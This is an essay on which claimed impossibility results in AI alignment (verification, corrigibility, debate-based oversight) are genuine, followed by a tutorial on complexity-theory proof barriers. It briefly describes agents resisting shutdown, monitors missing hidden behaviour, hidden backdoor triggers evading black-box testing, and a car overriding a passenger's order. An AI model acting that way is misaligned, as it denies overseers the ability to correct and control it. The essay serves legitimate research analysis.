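# Genuine impossibility and limits of technique in arguments about AI alignment

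## What is claimed to be impossible, and the concepts needed to judge it

Some theorems in theoretical computer science rule out a task entirely, while others rule out only one way of proving something. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt, so anyone who offers a universal halting checker is mistaken, whatever its design. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. A relativizing proof is one that would still work if every program in it could consult the same outside source of answers. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems take, call a result like this a barrier. It leaves the question itself open, and they usually respond by looking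 for a different kind of proof.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Many papers now argue that part of this effort is impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, from theorems about combining many people's preferences to arguments about the limits of training on rewards. Some of these arguments resemble Turing's theorem. Others depend on an unproved assumption or apply to only one kind of design, and some show only that certain methods have failed so far. Anyone deciding what to do about AI needs to tell these apart, because a proof that something can't be built calls for a different response than a series of failed attempts.

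### The claims under review

The most common claim concerns verification, which means establishing that a system is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can check highly expressive AI systems in a practical amount of computing time while never certifying an unsafe system and never rejecting a safe one. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that nobody can formally certify alignment for a system that faces an open-ended range of inputs.

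Gumbau Mezquita also argues that, for systems that rewrite their own code, no algorithm can determine in general whether the safety property will still hold after the system's next change to itself, even if a certificate is correct today.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about when agents resist shutdown. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents it, an agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed.

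Another claim is about agreement on values. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) modelled alignment as an exchange of messages that continues until people and AI systems have nearly the same estimate of how good each outcome is. He found that the amount of communication needed grows with the number of possible situations, even when every participant is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

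The last claim concerns scalable oversight, which covers methods that let a weaker judge reliably check the work of a more capable system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other while a human decides which gave the truer and more useful information. The negative results in this area concern how much such a judge can check and what resources that takes.

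### Problems, algorithms and hardness

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as whether a given whole number is prime. Whether 91 is prime is one instance of that problem. An algorithm for a decision problem is a finite list of mechanical steps that ends with the right answer on every input. A problem is undecidable if no such algorithm exists. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually halt. Running a program that halts will eventually reveal that it does, but while a program is still running, an observer may never be able to safely conclude that it will run forever.

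Undecidability applies to whole families of inputs. Any particular program either halts or doesn't, so either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer for it, even if nobody knows which. Whether anyone can prove the answer is a separate question. An undecidability theorem alone therefore doesn't show that nobody can establish the safety of a particular AI system.

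Theorists usually prove a new problem hard by a reduction, a procedure that turns each instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new one. For any program Q, one can write an agent that runs Q in a sealed simulation and deletes its owner's files if and only if Q halts. A checker that could decide for every agent whether it ever deletes files could then decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

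Many decidable problems take too long to solve in practice. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of the input's length in steps, such as the square or cube. For an input of length 100, the square is 10,000 steps. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power of 100 steps would need about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. P is the class of decision problems solvable in polynomial time.

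NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is the question of whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" true. Setting x and z to true and y to false works, which is easy to check. Finding such a setting is harder, since a formula with 100 variables has 2 to the power of 100 possible settings. coNP is the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short certificate. "Is this formula false under every setting?" is a coNP question, because a single setting that makes the formula true proves that the answer is "no". Safety questions are often similar, since one bad input is enough to show that a neural network is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires proving a claim about all inputs, which has no obvious short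 proof.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. The formula problem was the first problem known to be NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, and P would equal NP. Most theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that some alignment task is NP-hard therefore rules out a fast general algorithm only if P and NP differ.

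PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP. Suppose two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it. A full winning strategy must answer every possible sequence of replies, so writing it out as a certificate would usually take exponential space.

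All these hardness results describe the worst case, where an algorithm must be right, or fast, on every input. Many individual inputs are easy, and engineers routinely solve formulas with huge numbers of variables when the formulas come from practical work. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but even he accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code and fully controlled.

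### Verifiers, provers and access

A verifier is a procedure, or a person following one, that decides whether to accept a claim about a system or its output. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim and complete if it never rejects a true one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Useful verifiers often give up some completeness. For example, a verifier that certifies a program as halting only if the program contains no loops and no self-calls is sound, fast and simple, but it rejects many programs that do halt. Turing's theorem does not rule out such a verifier, because the theorem applies only to procedures that answer correctly for every program.

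A verifier's access to a system matters as much as its speed. With black-box access, it sees only the system's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, it can also read the code or the weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Suppose a program takes a string of 100 bits and behaves well unless it receives one particular string, which makes it wipe the disk. If the designer picked that trigger at random, a black-box tester who tries a billion strings has less than one chance in 10 to the power of 21 of finding it. A white-box reader may find it in a line of code that compares the input with a stored string. If a cautious designer stored only a scrambled fingerprint of the trigger, the reader would learn that a trigger probably exists, but not what it is.

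An oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can query but whose inner workings it cannot inspect. Researchers on oversight often treat human judgment this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models an AI system's work as a computation in which humans can judge each step. For example, a program that summarises 10,000 product reviews might ask a person whether each one is favourable and then count the answers. The person is the oracle because the program can get these judgments only by asking, whereas anyone can inspect how it counts them.

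An interactive proof lets a verifier question a more powerful prover instead of reading a finished certificate. For example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, so a false claim survives 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The verifier becomes confident of something she cannot see for herself, although soundness in interactive proofs allows a small chance of error, which she can shrink by adding rounds.

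Debate adds a second prover who opposes the first. This resembles the game with the formula, and Irving and colleagues used the analogy to argue that a polynomial-time judge could settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. A single prover can also reach PSPACE, but the proof needs to look inside the computation. Earlier results on single-prover proofs therefore do not carry over to AI safety when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgment, and *How to Avoid Debate* starts from this gap.

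### What people conclude from the claims

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) bases his case on much more than computation. He first argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people disagree with one another and change their minds, and AI systems may change the values people later use to judge them. In his view, judging a system by its results does not help, because critics can then relabel it in hindsight. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would reasonably have thought it aligned, but if transformers caused severe social harm decades later, the same act would count as misaligned.

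Großmann argues that even if someone does fix a target, there is no general guarantee that a complex system will meet it across open-ended conditions of use. He cites hardness results showing that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, EXPSPACE-complete for one type of transformer (EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory), and undecidable for sufficiently expressive programs in general. His other evidence includes monitors that miss hidden behaviour and training that optimises an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. He also points out that, at scale, a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion.

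Perfect alignment of each system would still not satisfy him, for two reasons. Groups of well-behaved agents can still behave badly, and institutions that rely on effort as a filter can break down when AI makes comments or legal filings almost effortless to submit.

Großmann acknowledges that the hardness theorems are general worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He also accepts that narrow, well-specified alignment problems may be solvable. He defends worst-case reasoning on the grounds that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. That seems right against anyone who promises one procedure for certifying any system, but it is a weaker argument against a developer who designs a single system to be easy to check. The best-known proposal of that sort combines a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier.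 Großmann replies that its guarantee is only as good as the world model. That may well be true, but it is a doubt about modelling, and no theorem about computation supports it.

His practical conclusion is fairly moderate. He wants developers and governments to treat AI safety as continuing work, monitor effects on society after deployment, hold those who deploy AI agents responsible, and invest in resilient institutions now. He objects to the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, because it assumes that alignment has a final solution.

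On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence that would still allow narrow AI tools. He compared the search for control to the search for perpetual motion. The "perpetual safety machine" he thinks people are looking for could never make a mistake, despite self-improvement, hacking and malicious users. His 2022 paper makes the argument at greater length. He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before investing in it, and that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable. He concentrates on the hardest variant, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would cover the easier ones. But the easier variants might be solvable even if the hardest is not. Yampolskiy leaves most of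 them to future work, and holds that solving them would not be enough because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when extinction is at stake.

Part of Yampolskiy's case depends on what control means. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, drive on to a rest stop because it guesses what the passenger needs, or ignore the order and take the passenger to the gym. Relying more on the car's judgment gives the passenger less control, but more literal obedience leaves the car more exposed to foolish or malicious orders. Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement gives both control and safety. A reader who would settle for the rest stop need not accept that conclusion, and computability theory does not force a choice between control and safety.

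Others who oppose building general AI argue from the limits of feedback. They say that any method of control must sense a machine's effects, compare them with a standard and correct them, but that a finite machine cannot track all its effects in a world more complicated than itself. Over time, they argue, the effects that help the hardware persist would come to dominate, and conditions that suit machines would replace those that human bodies need. This argument has circulated as a sketch, without a formal derivation.

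Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, separated two senses of "impossible" in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. One is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other is "I can't see any way to do that". He said he had only ever meant the second. He also warned that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. His later essay *AGI Ruin* is deeply pessimistic about whether people will find the methods in time to survive, but it expressly does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

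Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, is more hopeful about the lack of a solution. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he said that cleanly stated algorithmic problems tend to be either provably impossible or solvable with moderate effort, so a few years without success are weak evidence of great difficulty. Even a proof that no perfectly scalable alignment method exists would not necessarily be damning, in his view, since a method that nearly always works might remain. Critics of the perpetual-motion comparison add that physicists have overwhelming evidence for the laws of thermodynamics, and that alignment has no comparable law. They expect few impossibility theorems to hold under useful assumptions. Large neural networks are so expressive that researchers struggle to prove anything about their behaviour, which makes impossibility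 as well as safety hard to prove. On this view, a project needs only one design that works, while most of the theorems concern methods that would have to work for all designs.

Some researchers want to use impossibility results as design tools. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, invites work on when oversight protocols have good outcomes and when they provably cannot. It also invites work on problems that people want solved in practice but for which no exchange between prover and verifier can guarantee safety. Nayebi (2025) takes a similar approach in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, his slides for the institute's conference that October. He looks for costs that appear even under ideal conditions, reasoning that real systems will not escape them, and then for practical strategies that avoid the settings where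 those costs arise.

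## How complexity theorists show that a kind of proof cannot work

The 1975 theorem of Baker, Gill and Solovay relies on the principle that a method of proof can't establish a claim if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Scott Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017) explains the theorem this way, as a barrier to settling P versus NP. Theorists have found two more such barriers since the 1975 theorem, and cryptographers have found related ones for their own constructions.

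### Two oracles for P and NP

Many early proofs in complexity theory have one program run another and react to the result. One example is the proof that some problems solvable in exponential time (the class EXP) have no polynomial-time algorithm. If a fast program could predict whether any given program halts within 2ⁿ steps, someone could write a program B that runs this predictor on B itself and does the opposite. B would loop forever if the prediction is "halts" and stop at once if it is "doesn't halt". The prediction about B would be wrong either way, so no fast predictor exists. Exponential time is enough to make the prediction, by running the given program for 2ⁿ steps.

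This proof doesn't depend on how either program works inside. If every program in it could query the same oracle, every step would still hold, so P and EXP differ relative to every oracle. A relativizing proof that P equals NP, or that they differ, would likewise hold relative to every oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay ruled out both kinds of proof by constructing one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which they differ.

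An oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem, such as the two-player formula game, makes P and NP equal. With this oracle, a polynomial-time machine can solve every problem in PSPACE, because each one reduces to the game. Certificates add no further power, because a machine with polynomial memory and no oracle could try every certificate in turn, reusing the same memory, and compute each oracle answer itself by working through the game's possible moves. Relative to this oracle, P and NP therefore both equal PSPACE.

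A designer can separate P from NP with an oracle that answers "yes" to at most one "planted" string of each length and "no" to every other string. The problem is to decide whether a planted string of length n exists. This problem is in NP relative to the oracle because the planted string serves as a certificate that a single query can check. A deterministic polynomial-time machine isn't given the certificate, so it has to search for the planted string.

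Suppose n is 20 and the machine makes n³ queries. It can query only 8,000 of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, less than 1%. The designer runs the machine and answers "no" to every query. If the output is that there is no planted string, she plants one among the 1,040,576 strings the machine never queried. If the output is that there is one, she plants nothing. The output is wrong in both cases, and it would be the same with the finished oracle, because every query would still get the answer "no".

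The argument works only when n is large enough. At n = 9 the machine could make 729 queries and there are only 512 strings, so it could check them all. From n = 10 onwards, 2ⁿ exceeds n³ (1,024 against 1,000 at n = 10), and it eventually exceeds every other polynomial too. The designer therefore goes through a list of all polynomial-time machines and defeats each at a different string length, choosing lengths so far apart that no later change to the oracle affects an earlier machine. Charles Bennett and John Gill later showed that P and NP differ relative to almost every oracle chosen at random, so the designer does not need to be so careful.

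The two oracles together prove the theorem, but they don't show whether P equals NP. Aaronson's 2010 blog post *Doing my oracle duty* pointed out that even if somebody found a fast algorithm for satisfying formulas, so that P equalled NP, the planted string would be just as hard to find. The algorithm needs a formula as input, and nobody can write a formula for an oracle they can only query.

Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani restated the theorem in terms of logic. On their account, a relativizing proof uses only a few general axioms about classes such as P. One such axiom is that if two problems are in P, then so is the problem of deciding whether both answers are "yes". The statement that P and NP differ can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms, but a proof that also uses other facts about computation might still settle the question.

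The planted-string argument does prove outright that every algorithm limited to queries needs exponentially many of them. In *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge*, Bouland, Chen and colleagues (2016) use oracles to prove limits of this kind for problems that cryptographers rely on being hard. Proving that no fast algorithm solves these problems would require separating P from NP, but an oracle makes it possible to prove, without any assumption, that certain black-box algorithms fail. The same construction can therefore be both a barrier for proofs and a real lower bound for algorithms with restricted access. Lower bounds on how many queries the judge of an AI debate must make are of this second kind.

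Oracle results can also lead to new algorithms. Daniel Simon found an oracle problem that quantum computers solve exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Peter Shor then noticed that factoring whole numbers involves a function that can replace the oracle, which gave him a fast quantum algorithm for factoring. Aaronson notes that this replacement made the speedup less certain, because Simon's is a theorem about queries, while Shor's would disappear if someone found a fast ordinary algorithm for factoring.

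### Arithmetization and IP = PSPACE

By the 1980s many theorists thought a problem was out of reach if its answer differed between oracles. John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had solved such a problem and that people generally attributed this to the current state of mathematics. One example concerned IP, the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier through an interactive proof. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had built an oracle relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proof, and theorists usually thought IP was only slightly larger than NP.

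Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found interactive proofs for every problem in coNP. Adi Shamir soon extended the result to all of PSPACE. Since an algorithm with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation, the class of problems with interactive proofs is equal to PSPACE. The new technique was arithmetization, which rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, these expressions agree with the logical ones, but they also have values when x is another number, such as 5. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, where only the remainder after division by some prime matters. If the prime is 101, then 120 is the same as 19, and −20 is the same as 81.

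Suppose a prover falsely claims that no setting of the variables makes the formula "(x or y) and not x" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes the polynomial q(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x), and adding up q over all four settings counts the ones that make the formula true. The total is 1, because only x false and y true works, but the prover claims it is 0. A verifier could check four settings herself, but a formula with 100 variables has far too many, so the protocol has her question the prover instead.

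The verifier first asks for q(x, 0) + q(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The correct answer is 1 − x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover needs values that add up to 0, so he has to send a different polynomial, say x − x². The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives −20, which is 81 modulo 101, while the correct value is −24, which is 77. She can't see the mistake yet, but the prover must now defend another false claim, that q(5, 0) and q(5, 1) add up to 81.

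She asks for q(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The correct polynomial, 16y − 20, doesn't give the total he needs, so he sends 20y − 20, which does. She picks 7 at random for y, and his polynomial gives 120, which is 19 modulo 101. With both variables fixed, she can compute q(5, 7) herself. It is 92, so she rejects the claim.

A cheating prover escapes detection only if a random choice lands on a point where his polynomial agrees with the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so his chance in each round is at most d divided by the size of the field. The verifier makes this chance tiny by choosing a field whose size is a prime much larger than 2ⁿ. A formula with 100 variables needs 100 rounds.

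The method fails for a formula that consults an oracle, because the verifier must end by evaluating the polynomial at points such as 5 and 7, and the oracle is defined only on strings of 0s and 1s. Oversight protocols that use a human judge as an oracle have the same problem.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that oracle results can be misleading evidence about how two complexity classes are related. Bennett and Gill had proposed that any relationship that holds for almost all oracles also holds with no oracle. The paper proved that IP and PSPACE differ relative to almost every oracle, although Shamir had shown that they are equal when there is no oracle.

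The proof concerns whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with little memory can decide this by going through all the strings and keeping count. A verifier who makes 8,000 queries at n = 20 has less than a 1% chance of querying a typical string. Suppose the number is odd and the prover convinces her of this. Changing the oracle's answer on one rarely queried string makes the number even, but a prover who gives the same replies as before will still convince her almost as often that it is odd. An interactive proof requires her to accept true claims more than two-thirds of the time and false ones less than one-third, so she must fail on one of the two oracles.

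Aaronson finds the result unsurprising and compares it to the fact that almost all real numbers are uncomputable, while the ones people care about, such as pi, are computable. The real world is a very particular case, and what holds for a typical oracle need not hold there. The result also depends on how interactive proofs are defined, since Chang and colleagues describe a slightly different class of them that equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. They conclude that random-oracle results shouldn't discourage anyone from trying to prove the opposite. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues went on to reconsider a principle that had been central to the field for almost two decades.

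### Natural proofs

Theorists had meanwhile turned to circuits because of relativization. A circuit is a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that handles inputs of one length. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so showing that some problem in NP has no such circuits would prove that P and NP differ. This approach requires looking at what the gates do, and oracles are no obstacle to it.

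In the 1980s several groups proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Fixing most of the inputs at random tends to make the output of a small shallow circuit constant, but parity is never constant while any input is still free. Researchers hoped to extend such arguments to deeper circuits, and eventually to circuits of any depth.

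In *Natural Proofs*, Razborov and Rudich (1999) explained why this plan was likely to fail, a result they had first published in 1993. They noticed that these proofs rely on a property that makes a function hard to compute. They called a property useful if no function with that property has polynomial-size circuits. It is constructive if an algorithm can recognise it from the function's truth table, the full list of its 2ⁿ outputs, in time polynomial in the length of that list. It is large if a random function has it with probability at least 1 divided by some fixed power of 2ⁿ. A natural property is both constructive and large. In the parity proofs, the property is roughly that fixing most of the function's inputs never makes it constant. This property is large because random functions almost always have it, and constructive because an algorithm can check it by trying every way of fixing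 the inputs.

A property that meets all three conditions would let an attacker break codes. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute once someone has chosen a secret key, but which nobody should be able to tell apart from random functions in a feasible amount of time. An attacker could write out an unknown function's truth table and test it for the property. A random function would pass reasonably often, but a pseudorandom function would never pass, because it has small circuits. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural property can be useful against polynomial-size circuits.

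The pseudorandom function must be strong enough to withstand the attack, which takes exponential time in n. Its designer can use a longer key. If breaking a key of k bits takes 2 to the power of the square root of k steps, then breaking a key of n⁴ bits takes 2 to the power of n² steps, far more than the attack takes. The barrier therefore needs functions that resist attacks of nearly this strength. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would show that P and NP differ.

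Razborov and Rudich did not need the assumption in one case. They proved that no natural proof can show that computing discrete logarithms, a problem on which much cryptography rests, requires circuits of exponential size. If the problem is not that hard, the claim is false and has no proof. If it is that hard, it can be used to build pseudorandom functions, which rule out a natural proof.

A proof can still succeed if it uses a property that few functions have, or one too complicated to recognise efficiently. Diagonalization, the self-reference argument that separates P from EXP, uses a rare property, the ability of a particular function to simulate every polynomial-time machine, which a random function can't do. Razborov and Rudich wrote that their results did not bear on the prospects of such arguments.

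In the lecture notes *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, Tell (2025) warns against reading too much into the theorem. Natural properties are defined mathematically, but there is no well-defined class of "natural proofs" for the theorem to rule out. Some people have nevertheless described it as covering every natural technique, or brought in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Tell thinks this discouraged researchers without good reason, since ways around the barrier were already well known when the result appeared. A relativizing proof is easier to identify, because one can give every machine in a finished proof an oracle and check whether the steps still work.

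### Algebrization

Arithmetization avoids the relativization barrier and diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier, so the obvious next step was to combine them. In 1998 Harry Buhrman, Lance Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf used this combination to prove that some problem in a class called MA-EXP has no polynomial-size circuits. A problem belongs to MA-EXP if its "yes" answers have exponentially long certificates that a randomised verifier can check in exponential time. Their result raised the hope that more proofs of this kind would settle P versus NP.

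Aaronson and Wigderson showed in their 2008 paper *Algebrization* that it would not. They considered an algebraic oracle, which supplies what arithmetization needs. It answers questions about strings of 0s and 1s, and it also gives the values of a low-degree polynomial that agrees with those answers. The verifier who needed a value at 5 and 7 can now query the oracle for it, so the proof that IP equals PSPACE works again.

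In their definition, a proof that class C lies inside class D algebrizes if it still works when C gets any ordinary oracle and D gets any algebraic version of that oracle. For a proof that C does not lie inside D, C gets the algebraic oracle and D gets the ordinary one. They found that all known results based on arithmetization algebrize, including the one about MA-EXP. They then built algebraic oracles relative to which P equals NP and others relative to which it does not, so no algebrizing proof can settle whether P equals NP.

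The oracle that makes the classes equal is again a PSPACE-complete problem, because a machine with polynomial memory can also compute the polynomial. Separating the classes took more care, since an algebraic oracle can reveal that a string has been planted. If the polynomial never raises a variable to a power higher than 1, its value when every variable is ½ is the average of the oracle's answers over all strings. At n = 20, a single query would return 1/1,048,576 if there is a planted string and 0 if there isn't. Part of Aaronson and Wigderson's solution was to allow squares of variables.

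Algebrization explains well why progress stopped where it did. The lower bound for MA-EXP has an algebrizing proof, but the same bound for NEXP cannot have one. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, in which the verifier cannot use randomness. Most theorists expect that allowing randomness would make no difference.

### Williams's theorem

In 2011 Ryan Williams proved an impossibility result by finding an algorithm. He showed that NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits of a type called ACC0. These circuits have a fixed number of layers and, besides the usual gates, may contain gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by some fixed number, such as 6.

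The algorithm decides whether any input makes a given ACC0 circuit output "true", and does so slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Earlier work had shown that such a circuit is equivalent to a polynomial with fairly few terms followed by a simple function. A computer can quickly tabulate such a polynomial over all inputs. Williams first builds a larger circuit that covers every setting of a few variables, which leaves a smaller table to fill in. Removing 10 variables, for example, shrinks the table by a factor of 1,024.

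He then assumes that NEXP has small ACC0 circuits and derives a contradiction. Take any problem whose "yes" answers have certificates that a machine can check in about 2ⁿ steps. Each instance can be turned into an enormous formula, and a small circuit can output any clause of that formula given the clause's number. Under the assumption, if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, a small ACC0 circuit can describe that setting. A machine can guess this circuit and combine it with the one for the formula to get an ACC0 circuit that tests whether a given clause fails. The new algorithm can then check whether any clause fails in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Every problem of this kind could therefore be solved faster, which contradicts a theorem from the 1970s that some of them need the full time.

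The proof depends on the inner structure of ACC0 circuits, so it neither relativizes nor algebrizes, and Aaronson notes that the theorem is false relative to some ordinary and algebraic oracles. The proof also avoids the natural proofs barrier, because it ends with diagonalization. But nobody knows whether that barrier applies to ACC0 in the first place, since it does so only if ACC0 circuits can compute pseudorandom functions.

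The theorem is a long way from P versus NP, since NEXP is far larger than NP and ACC0 circuits are far weaker than general ones. But by the same method, a similar speedup for general circuits, of a little more than a polynomial factor over brute force, would show that NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits. Aaronson says it is too early to ask whether a fourth barrier will stop this approach, because nobody can define the limits of a technique until there are several successful examples of it.

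Progress on general circuits has been slower. According to Tell, researchers in 2025 still had not ruled out polynomial-size circuits even for EXP with an NP oracle, a class at least as large as NEXP.

### The new barriers of November 2025

Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, observe that every super-polynomial lower bound they know of for unrestricted circuits algebrizes. They then identify several improvements that algebrizing proofs cannot make.

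The argument uses a puzzle for two players, Alice and Bob, who each hold a list of m strings of n bits. They must agree on a string that cannot be made by combining one of Alice's strings with one of Bob's, writing 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they match. A random guess nearly always works. With n = 100 and lists of 10,000 strings, at most 100 million of the about 10^30 possible strings are combinations. But to be much more reliable than a random guess, the players must exchange a number of bits roughly proportional to the length of their lists.

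Finding missing strings efficiently corresponds to proving circuit lower bounds, because a truth table missing from a list of all those that small circuits produce must belong to a function with no small circuit. Aaronson and Wigderson had shown how to turn queries to an algebraic oracle into a conversation between two players who each hold half of the oracle, so a puzzle that needs a long conversation leads to a new barrier. An easier puzzle, in which the players look for a string on neither list, would not have worked, because they can solve it with little communication by using binary search.

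The proof about MA-EXP shows that a problem is hard at infinitely many input lengths, but it doesn't rule out small circuits at other lengths. Chen and colleagues show that no algebrizing proof can extend the hardness to every length for the closely related class of promise problems, where an algorithm may ignore some inputs. They also show that no algebrizing proof can establish a lower bound even slightly above linear for BPE, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in single-exponential time. Aaronson and Wigderson had already proved a similar result, but the new one doesn't need squared variables, so it also covers a cleaner version of algebrization that other researchers have since proposed.

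The known technique for MA-EXP proves lower bounds just below half-exponential circuit size. A half-exponential function is one that gives roughly 2ⁿ when applied twice. Their last result shows that algebrizing methods cannot prove a larger bound for a natural part of the class that includes the known hard problem. They could not prove this for the whole class, so a different hard problem might still allow an algebrizing proof of a larger bound.

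### Black-box barriers in cryptography

Cryptographers often build one tool from another. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich asked whether key agreement can be built from a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling strings that is easy to apply but hard to reverse. Key agreement lets two people who have never met settle on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they say.

In a world where everyone can query a random permutation, reversing it requires a brute-force search, so the permutation is one-way even if P equals NP. Two parties trying to agree on a secret key can share a secret only through queries that both of them made. If P equals NP, an eavesdropper can efficiently work out which queries are likely, given the conversation, and make them herself. So anyone who proves a key agreement scheme secure using only black-box access to the permutation must also prove that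 P and NP differ.

Impagliazzo and Rudich ruled out only the standard way of deriving key agreement from one-way permutations, not key agreement itself. People use key agreement every time they open a secure web page, and it rests on problems with more structure, such as discrete logarithms. Most cryptographers believe that one-way permutations and key agreement both exist.

Boaz Barak got past a different black-box barrier in 2001. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. To show that a protocol is zero-knowledge, cryptographers write a simulator, a program that produces a realistic conversation without knowing the prover's secret. If the verifier could have generated the conversation alone, she learned nothing from it. Earlier simulators all treated the verifier's program as a black box. Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had shown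 that such simulators cannot work for protocols with a fixed number of rounds in which the verifier sends only random bits, unless the problem is easy anyway.

Barak's simulator reads the verifier's code. In a simplified version of his protocol, the prover first sends a program in a sealed digital envelope whose contents he can't change. The verifier replies with a long random string. The prover then proves that either the original claim is true or the program in the envelope outputs that string, without revealing which. A cheating prover fails because he had to seal the envelope before seeing the string. The simulator puts the verifier's code in the envelope, and because that code outputs the string, the simulator can finish the conversation without the secret. Barak had to assume that certain secure hash functions exist, and his protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing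 power. Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem remains true because it never covered simulators that read the verifier's code.

Black-box reasoning can also make a scheme look safer than it is. Designers often prove a scheme secure by treating its hash function, which scrambles data into a short fingerprint, as a random oracle. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2000) constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function that could replace it. These schemes fail because an attacker can read a real hash function's code, which a random oracle doesn't have.

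The table below sets out these barriers.

| Barrier | What it rules out | What it assumes | What has evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativization (1975) | Proofs that P and NP are equal, or that they differ, that would still work if every machine had the same oracle | Nothing | Arithmetization, as in IP = PSPACE; Williams's theorem |
| Natural proofs (1993) | Proofs that a function has no polynomial-size circuits, if they rely on a property that is easy to recognise and common among random functions | Strong pseudorandom functions exist | Diagonalization; the lower bound for MA-EXP; Williams's theorem, if the barrier applies to ACC0 |
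| Algebrization (2008) | Proofs about P and NP that would still work with algebraic oracles | Nothing | Williams's theorem, for ACC0 circuits only |
| Black-box key agreement (1989) | Security proofs for key agreement that use a one-way permutation only as a black box, unless they also prove that P and NP differ | Nothing | Schemes based on structured problems such as discrete logarithms avoid the barrier by starting from a different assumption |
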